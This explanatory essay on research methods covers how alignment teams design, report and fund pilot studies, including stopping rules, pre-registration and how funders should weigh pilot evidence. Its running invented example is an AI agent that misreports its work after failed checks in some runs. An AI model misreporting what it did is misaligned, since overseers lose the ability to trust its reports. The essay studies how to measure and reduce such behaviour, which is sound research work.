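The team has to set its stopping rule before collecting data. If it instead tests its results at five evenly spaced points and stops as soon as the p-value falls below 5%, a useless intervention will appear to work about 14% of the time, because each test is another chance of a false positive. With ten tests, the figure is about 19%. A team that keeps adding runs and retesting indefinitely will eventually get a significant result whether or not the intervention works.

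A team can plan to check its results early and still keep the total false-positive rate at 5% by requiring stronger evidence at the early check. Under O'Brien and Fleming's widely used rule, a team that checks once, halfway through, stops the study if the p-value is below about 0.5%. Otherwise the study continues to the end, where the threshold is 4.8% instead of 5%. To keep 80% power, the team needs about 1% more runs, for a total of 356 per arm.

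If the true drop is 27 points, this study will almost always stop halfway, after 178 runs per arm. If it is 10 points, the study has about a 21% chance of stopping halfway. The team can also plan to abandon the study at that stage if the intervention arm is doing no better than the control arm. This rule would end about half of the studies of interventions that have no effect, and it would wrongly end only about 2% of those where the true drop is 10 points.

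Agent experiments suit this approach because results arrive quickly and nobody has to recruit more participants. Each stage should contain complete scenarios, run in both arms, in random order. Otherwise the first half might consist of the scenarios the team wrote first, which could be the ones where its paragraph works best. Even with a planned stopping rule, studies that stop early tend to overstate the effect, for the same reason that promising pilots do.

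### Can the pilot's runs count towards the main study?

In the invented example, including the 45 existing runs in the next study would be a mistake, since the team is going ahead partly because of how those runs turned out.

If the paragraph does nothing and the team adds 338 new runs per arm to the pilot's 15, the intervention starts with a lead of four runs. In the resulting study of 353 runs per arm, that lead roughly doubles the chance of a false positive in the intervention's favour, from 2.5% to about 5%. In a main study of 39 runs per arm, the chance rises to about 12%. If the team instead discards the pilot's 15 runs in each of the two arms, it loses about $60 worth of runs, plus whatever it spent on grading.

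Changes made after the pilot are another reason to discard its data. If the team has rewritten the paragraph, replaced a scenario or corrected the grader, the old and new runs measure different things. When Gringras tested commercial agent software, a scoring error counted the pronoun "I" as a multiple-choice answer. This made one product look 48 points better than another, but the gap was 15 points after the correction. He also replaced his original sycophancy questions after realising that they tested factual knowledge about AI, and analysed the answers to them separately as a control.

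This is why Gringras was sensible to discard the engineering pilot in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, which contained about 130 cases per configuration. He also ran separate exploratory probes to test how accuracy on a social bias benchmark changed under strongly worded instructions to look for bias. The probes shaped his hypotheses for a follow-up with 300 cases per condition, so counting them as evidence for those hypotheses would have been circular. The follow-up also shows what would have happened if he had sized it from the probes.

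| Model | Change in accuracy, 50 cases | Change in accuracy, 300 cases |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −12.0 points | −12.3 points |
| GPT-5.2 | −22.0 points | −13.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +4.0 points | −2.3 points |

A plan based on the DeepSeek probe would have been about right. For GPT-5.2, detecting 13 points would have required roughly three times as many cases as detecting 22. For Opus, the probe showed an effect in the wrong direction. Gringras intended to use new questions in the follow-up, but all 600 questions across its two benchmarks were also in his main dataset, and he reports the results as descriptive.

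New data can't fix a faulty experiment if they pass through the same software. In *What Does a Harness Repair?*, Xu and Chen (2026) describe a search for better prompts and settings around a small language model. The search found an improvement that held up on a second set of questions, but a later audit showed that the software had been sending the model the correct answers both times. Xu and Chen then planted known faults in a similar pipeline, and repeating the experiment reproduced the false result in 9 of 20 cases. A team should therefore read its pilot trajectories closely before paying for hundreds more.

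Pilot data can be pooled with the main study's data when the pilot was planned as the study's first stage, as with Navaie's first ten papers. The model, prompts, scenarios and grading rules must all stay the same, and the decision to continue must not depend on which arm did better, unless the analysis allows for that, as it does with a planned interim look. The team can still check whether runs finish and graders agree. It can also adjust the sample size using the overall misbehaviour rate, 13 of 45 in the example, as long as nobody splits that total by arm. This hardly affects the false positive rate, because nobody can tell from the total whether the intervention is ahead. Pooling is most useful when each observation is a training run or an expensive long task, because discarding 45 of them would be wasteful.

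## How should a pilot be written up?

A team should report its pilot as a test of whether a larger study is feasible, give the results for each arm with their uncertainty, and disclose the earlier versions it tried. Medicine has had a reporting standard for pilots since 2016. Alignment researchers have no equivalent, even though they can much more easily rerun an experiment until the result looks good.

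### The medical checklist

The pilot-trial extension of the *CONSORT 2010 statement* is a 26-item checklist for randomised pilots. Among other things, researchers should:

- put the word "pilot" or "feasibility" in the title
- state the objectives of the pilot itself, as well as the case for the larger trial
- give a reason for the number of participants
- report any criteria they set in advance for going ahead
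- describe important changes they made after the pilot began, and why
- give a measure of uncertainty, such as a 95% confidence interval, with every estimate
- explain what the results mean for the larger trial, including any changes to its design.

The checklist's developers, who surveyed 93 experts, agree with NCCIH that a pilot should not formally test whether the treatment works. A 95% interval shows readers how large or small the effect could be. They can also check whether it includes zero, so leaving out the p-value doesn't hide much.

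Some items that medical researchers report, such as how participants gave consent, have no counterpart in agent research, but others transfer easily. For example, medical researchers have to report how many people in each arm they assigned, treated and assessed. An agent team can likewise report how many runs in each arm started, finished and got far enough for the agent to have a chance to misbehave.

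Many medical pilots fall short of this standard. In the survey that Lee and colleagues cited, 21 of 26 pilots tested hypotheses about the treatment. *Introducing the CONSORT extension to pilot trials* (2018) lists other common failings, including unclear feasibility objectives, poorly described analysis plans, and no mention that the study was meant to inform a later one. Most journals had no policy on pilots, so reviewers had few standards to apply.

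### Why psychologists want every pilot disclosed

Psychologists rarely report their pilots at all. *A call for greater transparency in piloting* (Handley-Miner, Bochynska and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey of 135 psychology researchers, most of whom said they pilot at least 80% of their studies, though people who care about piloting may have been more likely to respond. The American Psychological Association's publication manual mentions piloting once in 446 pages and gives no advice on reporting it.

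One concern is that researchers choose which pilots to continue based on their results. Suppose they pilot several sets of short videos to study how such videos affect mood. They will naturally continue with the set that produced a clear effect. The effect may be real and may replicate with those videos, but it will probably be larger than the effect of typical videos. Readers can't judge this unless they know what else the researchers tried.

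Handley-Miner and colleagues recommend that authors acknowledge every pilot, describe the changes that followed from it, and share its materials and data where possible. Their hypothetical one-paragraph example covers three pilots, with 12, 32 and 5 participants. In the second, the researchers choose 16 of 24 short stories for their study without measuring the main outcome, so they cannot favour the stories that produce the result they want. An alignment team could similarly choose its scenarios before running any of them with the intervention.

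In 2026, an overlapping group (Seetahul, Elsherif and colleagues) followed up with *What Pilot Studies Can (and Cannot) Do for Validity in Psychological Research*. They support piloting but warn against treating it as a "consequence-free space for undocumented tinkering". They describe two practices that other researchers had simulated. In pilot-dropping, researchers abandon pilots with unpromising p-values and continue with the rest. In pilot-hacking, they try different analyses on the pilot data until one gives a small p-value, then collect more data and apply that analysis to the pilot and new data together. In the simulations, pilot-hacking was far more effective than pilot-dropping at producing significant results.

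A main study's result can be weaker evidence than it looks when readers don't know how many versions came before it, even if its p-value is valid. Seetahul and colleagues propose that researchers report any pilot they use to justify a substantive choice in the main study, without trying to define exactly what counts as a pilot. By that rule, an alignment team should report that it reworded its prompt after seeing how often the agent misbehaved, but it need not report a run that crashed because of a typo.

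### Pre-registration when a rerun costs pennies

In a pre-registration, researchers publicly commit to their hypotheses, methods and analysis before they collect data. Vaccaro proposes an adapted form for experiments with AI agents. Researchers would record the exact model version, settings and full text of every prompt, along with their rules for retries, refusals and exclusions. If an LLM judge scores the results, they would also specify its version and instructions in advance.

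Researchers should also disclose how many prompts and models they tried beforehand, and whether the results shaped their hypotheses. They can still use a pilot to change the study's design if they write down the rules for doing so in advance. In one of Vaccaro's examples, researchers commit to using harder questions from a backup set if the model's accuracy in the pilot is above 90%.

Reruns are easy to hide mainly because they are cheap and quick. Researchers who study people have to recruit and pay participants and get ethical approval, which limits how often they can start again. A team testing AI agents can rerun its experiment in an afternoon and report only the last attempt. Suppose the added paragraph in the invented pilot has no effect, and the true misbehaviour rate is 40% either way. About one pilot in ten would still show a drop of 27 points or more. A team that ran the whole pilot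 seven times would have an even chance of getting at least one such result. At $2 a run, that would cost about $630.

Vaccaro shows how much the choice of set-up can affect a result. The experiment tested anchoring, the tendency for a number someone has just seen to pull their estimates towards it. It combined nine models with different system prompts, questions, anchors and rules for outliers, making 2,430 versions. Depending on the version, the models showed stronger anchoring than people usually do, no anchoring, or the opposite effect. A researcher could pick three models that agreed and present them as a check on robustness.

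Publishing the code doesn't solve this, because it lets others repeat the final version without showing them the earlier ones. Some economists have argued that pre-registration has little benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that pre-registration matters more for cheap experiments, because cost no longer limits how many versions researchers can try.

A more serious objection to pre-registration is that a team can explore first and then register the version that worked best. Vaccaro's template includes a statement that data collection has not begun, but a dishonest team can still sign it. Pre-registration probably helps honest teams more, since they might otherwise forget how many versions they tried. A complete, dated log of the team's requests to the model would be harder to fake than a signed statement.

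### When a study departs from its plan

In *IatroBench*, Gringras (2026) tested whether six models give doctors medical information that they withhold from patients. He registered the study in advance and later published a table of the registered analyses, the ones he ran, and the differences between them, some of which were substantial.

| Registered plan | What Gringras did | Effect on the evidence |
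|---|---|---|
| Give every main-study response a detailed evaluation, and exclude pilot data | Evaluated 245 of 3,600 responses this way and added 540 from a pilot | 69% of these scores come from the pilot |
| Test each model for harmful omissions using averages by scenario, without empty responses | Used individual responses and gave empty ones the worst score | All six models pass the test, compared with five under the registered plan |
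| Check the detailed evaluation against physicians' scores | Did not run this check, and only 7 of the 100 responses that physicians scored had a detailed evaluation | The main scoring method is largely unchecked |
| Use no system prompt | Added one generic sentence | Unknown |

The pilot data matter most because they supply most of the scores behind the main result here, whereas Gringras had discarded the engineering pilot in *Safety Under Scaffolding*. He also chose scenarios partly by how models had behaved in pilots, so pilot scores may exaggerate the problem.

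Because he disclosed all this, readers can look for evidence that depends less on the pilot. In the detailed evaluation, omissions were 0.38 points more harmful for patients than for doctors on a scale from 0 to 4, averaged over five models. When a separate LLM judge scored the whole main study, the gap was 0.22 (interval 0.10 to 0.36). The two figures differ in both judge and data, but the second supports the direction of the effect and suggests it may be smaller.

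However, disclosure cannot replace lost data. Gringras did not keep full records of the 245 detailed evaluations from the main study, so some of the secondary results cannot be recomputed.

### Caveats that don't reach the abstract

*Holographic Invariant Storage* (Scrivens, 2026) proposes a way to stop a model from gradually neglecting its safety instructions in a long conversation. The system stores an instruction outside the conversation and reinserts it when a similarity score falls below a threshold. Most of the paper is mathematical, but an appendix describes a pilot with four small open models and six conditions. Each model went through the same scripted conversation 30 times per condition, and a keyword filter checked its responses to 14 unsafe requests.

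The smallest model handled 78% of the unsafe requests safely without reminders and 84% with the new system. The p-value for this improvement was 1.3%, or 6.5% after correction for five comparisons. A simple timer that repeated the instruction about equally often reached 82%, which was not significantly different from the new system (p = 29%).

In Scrivens, the appendix describes the pilot's findings as estimates for planning a later study, "not as confirmatory evidence". Scrivens also acknowledges that there was only one script, that the keyword filter misses partial compliance, and that the comparison with the timer had about 15% power. Yet the abstract states that the pilot "confirms" an improvement in the smallest model, and a table caption wrongly describes the corrected p-value of 6.5% as significant at the 5% level. The caveat is most needed in the abstract, because many people read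 only that.

The sample size planned for the next study is also questionable. Scrivens uses the pilot's difference between the new system and the timer, 0.25 standard deviations, to calculate that about 200 conversations per condition would give 80% power. With the usual two-sided test, 200 per condition would give about 70% power, and reaching 80% would take about 250.

The larger problem is basing a plan on a pilot's estimate at all, since the 95% interval for this one runs from about −0.26 to +0.76. Scrivens could instead decide how large an advantage over a timer would justify the more complicated system. The pilot's difference of about two percentage points may be too small, even if it is real.

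### The same pilot, written up twice

Both of the following summaries describe the invented pilot, with a few extra details that are also invented. The first overclaims:

> **Honesty instructions reduce misbehaviour in AI agents.** We show that a short paragraph of instructions reduces agent misbehaviour by 67%. In 45 trajectories, misbehaviour fell from 40% to 13%, a marginally significant effect (one-sided p = 11%). A neutral prompt of the same length had almost no effect, which confirms that the content of our paragraph is responsible. A study with 39 runs per arm will have 80% power to replicate this result.

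The second is a fair account:

> **Instructions to report failed checks: a pilot study with one AI agent.** We wanted to know whether we could run a larger study of these instructions. We chose 45 runs to have a 90% chance of seeing any fault that affects 5% of runs. One model completed five scenarios three times in each of three arms, in random order. All runs finished, and two graders agreed on 41 of 45. The agent reached the failed check in only 34 of 45 runs (95% interval 61% to 86%). This was below the 36 we had required in advance, so we will rewrite one scenario in which the agent often failed to log in. The agent misreported its work in 6 of 15 runs with no added text, 5 of 15 with a neutral text and 2 of 15 with the instructions. The interval for the difference between no added text and the instructions runs from a 5-point increase to a 53-point drop, and is probably too narrow because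 there were only five scenarios. We draw no conclusion about whether the instructions work. We had tried four earlier wordings on two of these scenarios and kept the one that seemed to work best. The main study will use new scenarios, exclude these runs and be large enough to detect a 10-point drop.

| Overclaiming version | Fair version | Why the difference matters |
|---|---|---|
| "in AI agents" | "with one AI agent" | The team tested a single model. |
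| "We show that" | "We draw no conclusion" | Useless instructions would produce a drop this large in about one pilot in ten. |
| "by 67%" | "6 of 15", "2 of 15" | The percentage rests on a difference of four runs. One more case in the intervention arm would make it 50%. |
| "marginally significant" | An interval and no p-value | The result missed the usual threshold even with a one-sided test. The two-sided p-value is 21%. |
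| "confirms that the content of our paragraph is responsible" | "5 of 15 with a neutral text" | The intervention beat the neutral text by three runs, and the interval runs from −11 to +47 points. |
| "39 runs per arm" | "large enough to detect a 10-point drop" | The first plan assumes that the pilot measured the effect correctly. |
| No mention of earlier wordings | "four earlier wordings" | The team tuned its instructions on two of the five scenarios, so they may work less well on others. |
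| No feasibility results | Runs, graders and the scenario that needs rewriting | These results tell the team what to fix before the main study. |

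## How should a funder read pilot evidence for a safety intervention?

A favourable pilot should make a funder slightly more confident in the intervention, and considerably more confident that the team can run a larger study. A funder who saw a 20% chance that the intervention was worthwhile should raise this to about 33% after a result in the right direction, but only to 21% if the team ran five pilots and submitted the best. Either estimate can justify paying for a larger test, but both are far below what a company would need before relying on the intervention in a deployed system.

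### What funders ask for now

The main funders of alignment research rarely ask for pilot results. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute launched a large international call for proposals. Its *Alignment Project Application Guidance* required applicants to describe the problem and their deliverables in up to 500 words each, justify their budget in up to 200, and list up to five earlier research outputs. Applicants could mention a pilot under "additional information", but were not asked for one. The Institute judged whether each proposal was relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and whether the team was likely to deliver. More than 800 teams applied and 60 received grants, according to the Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

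Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, set aside about $40 million for technical safety research in its *Request for Proposals* (2025). Applicants began with a 300-word expression of interest, and those who advanced supplied research plans, a timeline and a budget. For small grants, the only further step would usually be a short video call. The accompanying guide, *TAIS RFP* (2025), says that people with entirely new ideas for aligning superintelligence could receive a "planning grant" for three or six months, which in rare cases would cover a small pilot.

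The Long-Term Future Fund, which specialised in small and speculative projects, is closing. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, its managers say about three quarters of the remaining money will go to existing applicants and similar projects, mainly through a new platform called Lightcone Commons. The rest will help start a successor, the Transformative AI Fund. Applications to Lightcone Commons must have sections on the work, the use of the money, the people and the logistics, according to its *Apply for funding* page. EA Funds, which runs the successor fund, says a first grant of $25,000 often decides whether a pilot happens. Manifund gives budgets to individual "regrantors", who choose projects using their own judgement and contacts. In 2025, 13 of them gave away $2 million.

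These funders mostly see pilots as something to pay for rather than require. For example, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, a 2026 call with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and others, offers up to $300,000 in one tier for pilots, exploratory projects and focused investigations, and up to $1 million in another for more ambitious work.

Funders rely heavily on people and their past work in place of pilot data. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a report on the Long-Term Future Fund's grants, includes a $220,000 grant to the alignment researcher Alexander Turner. Oliver Habryka, who evaluated the grant, disagreed quite strongly with the direction of Turner's research but thought Turner had produced more insight than expected. A track record is good evidence that someone can do research but provides little evidence about whether a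 particular intervention works, so a reviewer may be tempted to give a volunteered pilot result more weight than it deserves.

### Reviewers who want efficacy anyway

NCCIH, part of the US National Institutes of Health, rejects tests of "preliminary efficacy" in pilots. Many reviewers of medical research still want them, according to Gregorich (2018), who sides with NCCIH in *Controversies and Unresolved Issues in the Design of Randomized Controlled Trials*, a seminar at the University of California, San Francisco.

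Gregorich advises applicants to explain in the proposal why their pilot will not estimate an effect, and to cite NCCIH. NIH reviewers tend to accept a clear explanation. But some then ask for confidence intervals around the feasibility targets, and Gregorich recommends refusing this request too, because a pilot is too small to estimate anything precisely. Refusing the intervals goes too far for agent research, because Lewis and colleagues showed that 45 observations can distinguish between some feasibility thresholds. A funder should want to know which thresholds a pilot can distinguish.

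Gregorich also objects on ethical grounds to reviewers asking for proof of promise before a trial. Doctors may randomly assign patients to treatments only while they are uncertain which is better, a condition called equipoise, and proof of promise would remove some of that uncertainty. Researchers have no such duty to an AI agent in a control arm, so an alignment funder is free to look for promise, but a small pilot provides very little statistical evidence of it.

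### How far should a favourable pilot move a funder?

Suppose that a funder gives the added paragraph in the invented pilot a 20% chance of being worthwhile, which here means that it halves misbehaviour from 40% to 20%. The odds are 1 to 4. A favourable direction is about twice as likely if the paragraph halves misbehaviour as if it does nothing, so the funder multiplies the odds by 2:

1 : 4 → 2 : 4, or a probability of 2/6 ≈ 33%

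The funder's starting estimate matters as much as the pilot's result. A sceptic who started at 5% would move to only about 10% after the same pilot. Nobody knows how often safety interventions work, so the 20% starting estimate is a judgement, and a funder should write it down before seeing the results.

This calculation assumes that the funder would have seen the pilot whatever it found. Suppose instead that the team runs five pilots of the same paragraph and submits the best one. If the paragraph does nothing, each pilot has a 43% chance of favouring it, and the chance that at least one does is:

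1 − (1 − 0.43)^5 ≈ 94%

A funder is almost certain to see at least one favourable pilot whether or not the paragraph halves misbehaviour.

| Pilots run, best one submitted | Favourable result if there is no effect | Favourable result if misbehaviour halves | Likelihood ratio | A 20% prior becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 85% | 2.0 | 33% |
| 2 | 67% | 98% | 1.5 | 27% |
| 3 | 81% | 99.6% | 1.2 | 23% |
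| 5 | 94% | over 99.9% | 1.07 | 21% |
| 10 | 99.6% | over 99.9% | 1.00 | 20% |

A large drop is less likely to appear by chance, but if the intervention had no effect, at least one of five pilots would still show a drop of 27 points or more about 40% of the time.

The other four pilots are valuable if the team reports them. If all five favoured the paragraph, the funder's estimate should rise from 20% to about 89%. If four did, it should rise to about 51%. If only three did, it should fall to 12%, because an intervention that halved misbehaviour would usually do better.

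All of this applies to repeated pilots of one intervention, or of close variants that would succeed or fail together. If a team tests five unrelated ideas, the best result is still evidence about the idea that produced it. But the funder should start from the chance that any given idea from the team works, which may be lower than 20%, and should expect the best result to exaggerate the size of the effect.

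Funders should first ask an applicant how many pilots the team ran. A dated log is the best answer, and the provider's bill is a rough check. Forty-five short runs cost about $90, so a bill for $450 suggests that the team ran others. Funders should also make it safe to answer honestly. A team that tried five versions and reports them all has done nothing wrong, and if funders mark it down, the next applicant will report only one.

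### Paying for a test and relying on the result

How sure a funder needs to be depends on the decision. If a larger study costs $20,000, and identifying an intervention that works is worth $100,000 to the funder, the study is worth paying for if the intervention has more than a 20% chance of working. At 33%, the study is a good bet even though the intervention probably doesn't work.

Relying on the paragraph takes stronger evidence. Suppose a company checks every report the agent makes and wants to stop because the agent now has its honesty instructions. If trusting a useless paragraph would do 20 times as much harm as trusting a working one would do good, the company needs odds of at least 20 to 1 that the paragraph works, or a probability of just over 95%. Getting there from a 20% prior takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 80, and the direction of the pilot's result provides a ratio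 of only 2.

Even a good main study would not be conclusive. With 80% power and a 2.5% chance of a false positive in the intervention's favour, a significant result has a likelihood ratio of 0.80/0.025 = 32. It would raise the funder's probability that the intervention works from 20% to 89%. A second, independent study with the same result would raise it above 99%.

The company also has to consider the misbehaviour that remains. If the paragraph worked as well as it seemed to in the pilot, the agent would still misreport 13% of the tasks with a failed check. A study of that size also could not rule out rarer and worse behaviour, even if it found none.

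The company can also choose a middle option, which is to add the paragraph and keep all its checks. This decision needs hardly any evidence. The main danger is that people gradually pay less attention to the checks because they assume the paragraph is working.

### What is the pilot worth?

Information is valuable to a funder when it can change a decision. To estimate a pilot's net value, the funder takes the expected result of deciding after the pilot, then subtracts the expected result of deciding now and the pilot's cost.

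Suppose the pilot costs $1,000, including five new scenarios and hand grading, and the main study costs $20,000 and, for simplicity, always gives the right answer. The funder starts with a 20% credence that the intervention works, and can either pay for the main study immediately or pay for the pilot first and continue only if the result favours the intervention. Under the second plan, the funder pays for the main study for 85% of the interventions that work and 43% of those that do nothing, or 51% of all proposals.

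| Value of identifying an intervention that works | Expected gain, main study immediately | Expected gain, pilot first |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | −$10,000 | −$2,800 |
| $100,000 | $0 | $5,700 |
| $200,000 | $20,000 | $22,700 |
| $300,000 | $40,000 | $39,700 |
| $1,000,000 | $180,000 | $158,700 |

In the first row, the funder should decline the proposal. The pilot justifies its price if success is worth about $66,000 to $290,000, because it saves the funder from paying for many useless studies.

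In the last row, the pilot leaves the funder worse off on average. It saves an average of $9,700 in main studies, but there is a 3% chance that the intervention works and an unlucky pilot leads the funder to drop it. If a working intervention is worth $1 million, that is an expected loss of $30,000. The funder should pay for the $20,000 main study even after an unfavourable pilot, because there is still a 6% chance that the intervention works, which is worth about $62,000.

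Many alignment funders are closer to the bottom of this table than the top. EA Funds expects most of its early-stage grants to return little and an occasional "home run" to make up for the rest. Manifund points to the $143,000 that its regrantors gave in 2023 to start Timaeus, a research organisation. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Manifund argues that this one investment has repaid the $5.2 million it has spent on regranting, though that calculation counts money raised later rather than research results. Still, a funder who depends on rare successes should be very reluctant to miss one because of two or three unlucky runs.

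A funder can reduce this risk cheaply by repeating an unfavourable pilot. If the funder drops an idea only after two unfavourable pilots, the chance of losing one that halves misbehaviour falls from 15% to about 2%, but the chance that a useless intervention gets through rises from 43% to 67%. Undisclosed pilots are misleading because they raise the chance of a false positive in the same way, but here the funder knows about both attempts and can allow for them.

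The pilot's feasibility results may be worth more than its weak evidence about the effect. If one main study in four would fail because of a fault that a pilot would reveal 90% of the time, finding such faults early saves an average of $4,500 per study. The team can usually fix the fault and continue, so finding it doesn't mean abandoning a good idea.

### Staged grants and replication

A funder can get most of these benefits by agreeing to the whole project but releasing the money in stages. Some funders already do something similar. The UK AI Security Institute pays teams monthly in arrears, after they report on their milestones. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's joint call, Schmidt Sciences funds large projects through a series of one-year grants, and funding for later years depends partly on progress towards the proposal's goals.

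The important choice is what to count as progress. If the next payment depends on a favourable pilot, a team with a useless paragraph can earn it 94% of the time by running five pilots. If the payment depends on progression criteria and a full report, the team has no reason to do this. The stages for the invented team might be as follows.

| Stage | Approximate cost | When the funder pays for the next stage |
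|---|---|---|
| Pilot | $1,000 | The team meets its progression criteria, or explains how it will fix each failure, and reports every attempt |
| First half of the main study | $10,000 | The planned interim look gives no reason to stop |
| Second half | $10,000 | The drop in misbehaviour is significant and large enough to matter |
| Replication by another team | $20,000 | – |

The funder will seldom have to pay for the last stage. With a 20% prior and the error rates above, about 18% of main studies would give a significant result in the intervention's favour, so promising a $20,000 replication adds an average of $3,600 per project.

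The second team should use the original paragraph and definition of misbehaviour, but write its own scenarios and check its own grading. Otherwise a biased judge, or software that leaks the answers, would produce the same false result twice. The two results would not be independent, so the funder could not multiply their likelihood ratios. Someone also has to request the replication, as Open Philanthropy did in one of its example projects, which was to find out whether a reported failure of adversarial training (training a model on inputs designed to make it misbehave) replicates and still occurs after small changes to the experiment.

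Staged funding can be hard on applicants. Payment in arrears is difficult for a team without savings, and the Institute considers advance payment only in exceptional cases. Some universities cannot hire a postdoctoral researcher until several years of salary are secure, so Schmidt Sciences sometimes pays for those years in advance. According to EA Funds, people who cannot get money in time may choose a safer option, such as a PhD. A sensible compromise is to commit salaries at the start and stage only the cost of the experiments. For short agent runs, this leaves little money to withhold, but the team still has to set its criteria in advance.

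### Questions for applicants

A funder can learn a lot about a pilot in a short call. Most good answers to the funder's questions take one sentence and refer to an existing document.

| Question | Raises confidence | Lowers confidence |
|---|---|---|
| How many pilots did you run, including earlier wordings? | "Five, and here are all the results" | "This is the one that worked" |
| When did you last change the prompt, the scenarios or the grading rules? | Before the first run that counts | While the runs were coming in |
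| What result would have made you stop? | A threshold with a date on it | "We would have improved the prompt" |
| How many different scenarios did you use, and how many models did you train? | The applicant gives these numbers before the number of trajectories | The applicant only mentions trajectories |
| Did the graders know which arm they were reading? | No, and people checked a sample from every arm | One LLM judge graded everything and nobody checked it |
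| Does the agent still finish its work? | The applicant has completion rates for each arm | The applicant measured only misbehaviour |
| Who wrote the scenarios? | Someone who had not seen the intervention | The person who wrote the prompt, on the same day |
| Why is the main study this size? | It can detect the smallest drop that would change a decision | It can detect the drop seen in the pilot |

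None of the answers on the right proves that the idea is bad. People often run their first experiments this way, and a funder can still support the next one. The answers mainly help the funder decide how much of the pilot's result to ignore. For example, if an applicant has no record of earlier attempts, it is safest to treat the likelihood ratio as 1 and judge the proposal as though there had been no pilot.

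### Does asking for pilots favour shallow work?

A team can pilot a paragraph of instructions in an afternoon. A training method may need ten training runs per arm before anyone can tell its effect from the variation between seeds, and a theorem produces no trajectories to measure. If funders required pilots, they would push researchers towards methods that can be tested quickly, even though the methods that matter most for very capable systems might be among those that take years.

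This is a good argument against requiring pilots, and current funders seem to agree. The UK AI Security Institute's 60 grants include work in mathematics, learning theory and economics. One project, led by the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, studies how rules and incentives could help control AI systems. Bergal and colleagues report a $100,000 grant to Vanessa Kosoy for a mathematical research agenda. Habryka, who evaluated this grant too, had engaged relatively little with the agenda's central ideas and relied on references and Kosoy's contributions to online discussions.

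The objection that pilots bias funding towards quick work is weaker when funders read pilots correctly. A favourable pilot raises the prompt project's chance of success from 20% to 33%, so its expected value less than doubles. A theoretical project with a 5% chance of success would still be the better investment if success were worth ten times as much. The bias comes largely from treating a result of 6 out of 15 against 2 out of 15 as conclusive.

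Funders can also ask slower projects for a different kind of early evidence. Open Philanthropy wanted theorists to check their claims against experiments regularly, first in small artificial models and then in real language models as soon as possible. It asked people proposing new model architectures how much computing power they would need to learn whether the idea works at all, and how much to compare it with existing methods. Grants can naturally follow these stages. Funders can also pay for early tests that are expensive. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in computing credits for safety research on open-weight models, including work on training methods.

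Some bias towards empirical work will remain, since a reviewer can check a table of results faster than a proof. But judging applicants by reputation favours people the funders already know. A commenter on the Long-Term Future Fund's announcement pointed out that, in such a small field, many recipients will be friends or former colleagues of the people allocating the money. For an applicant without references, an honest pilot costing a few hundred dollars may be the best way to show that they can run an experiment.
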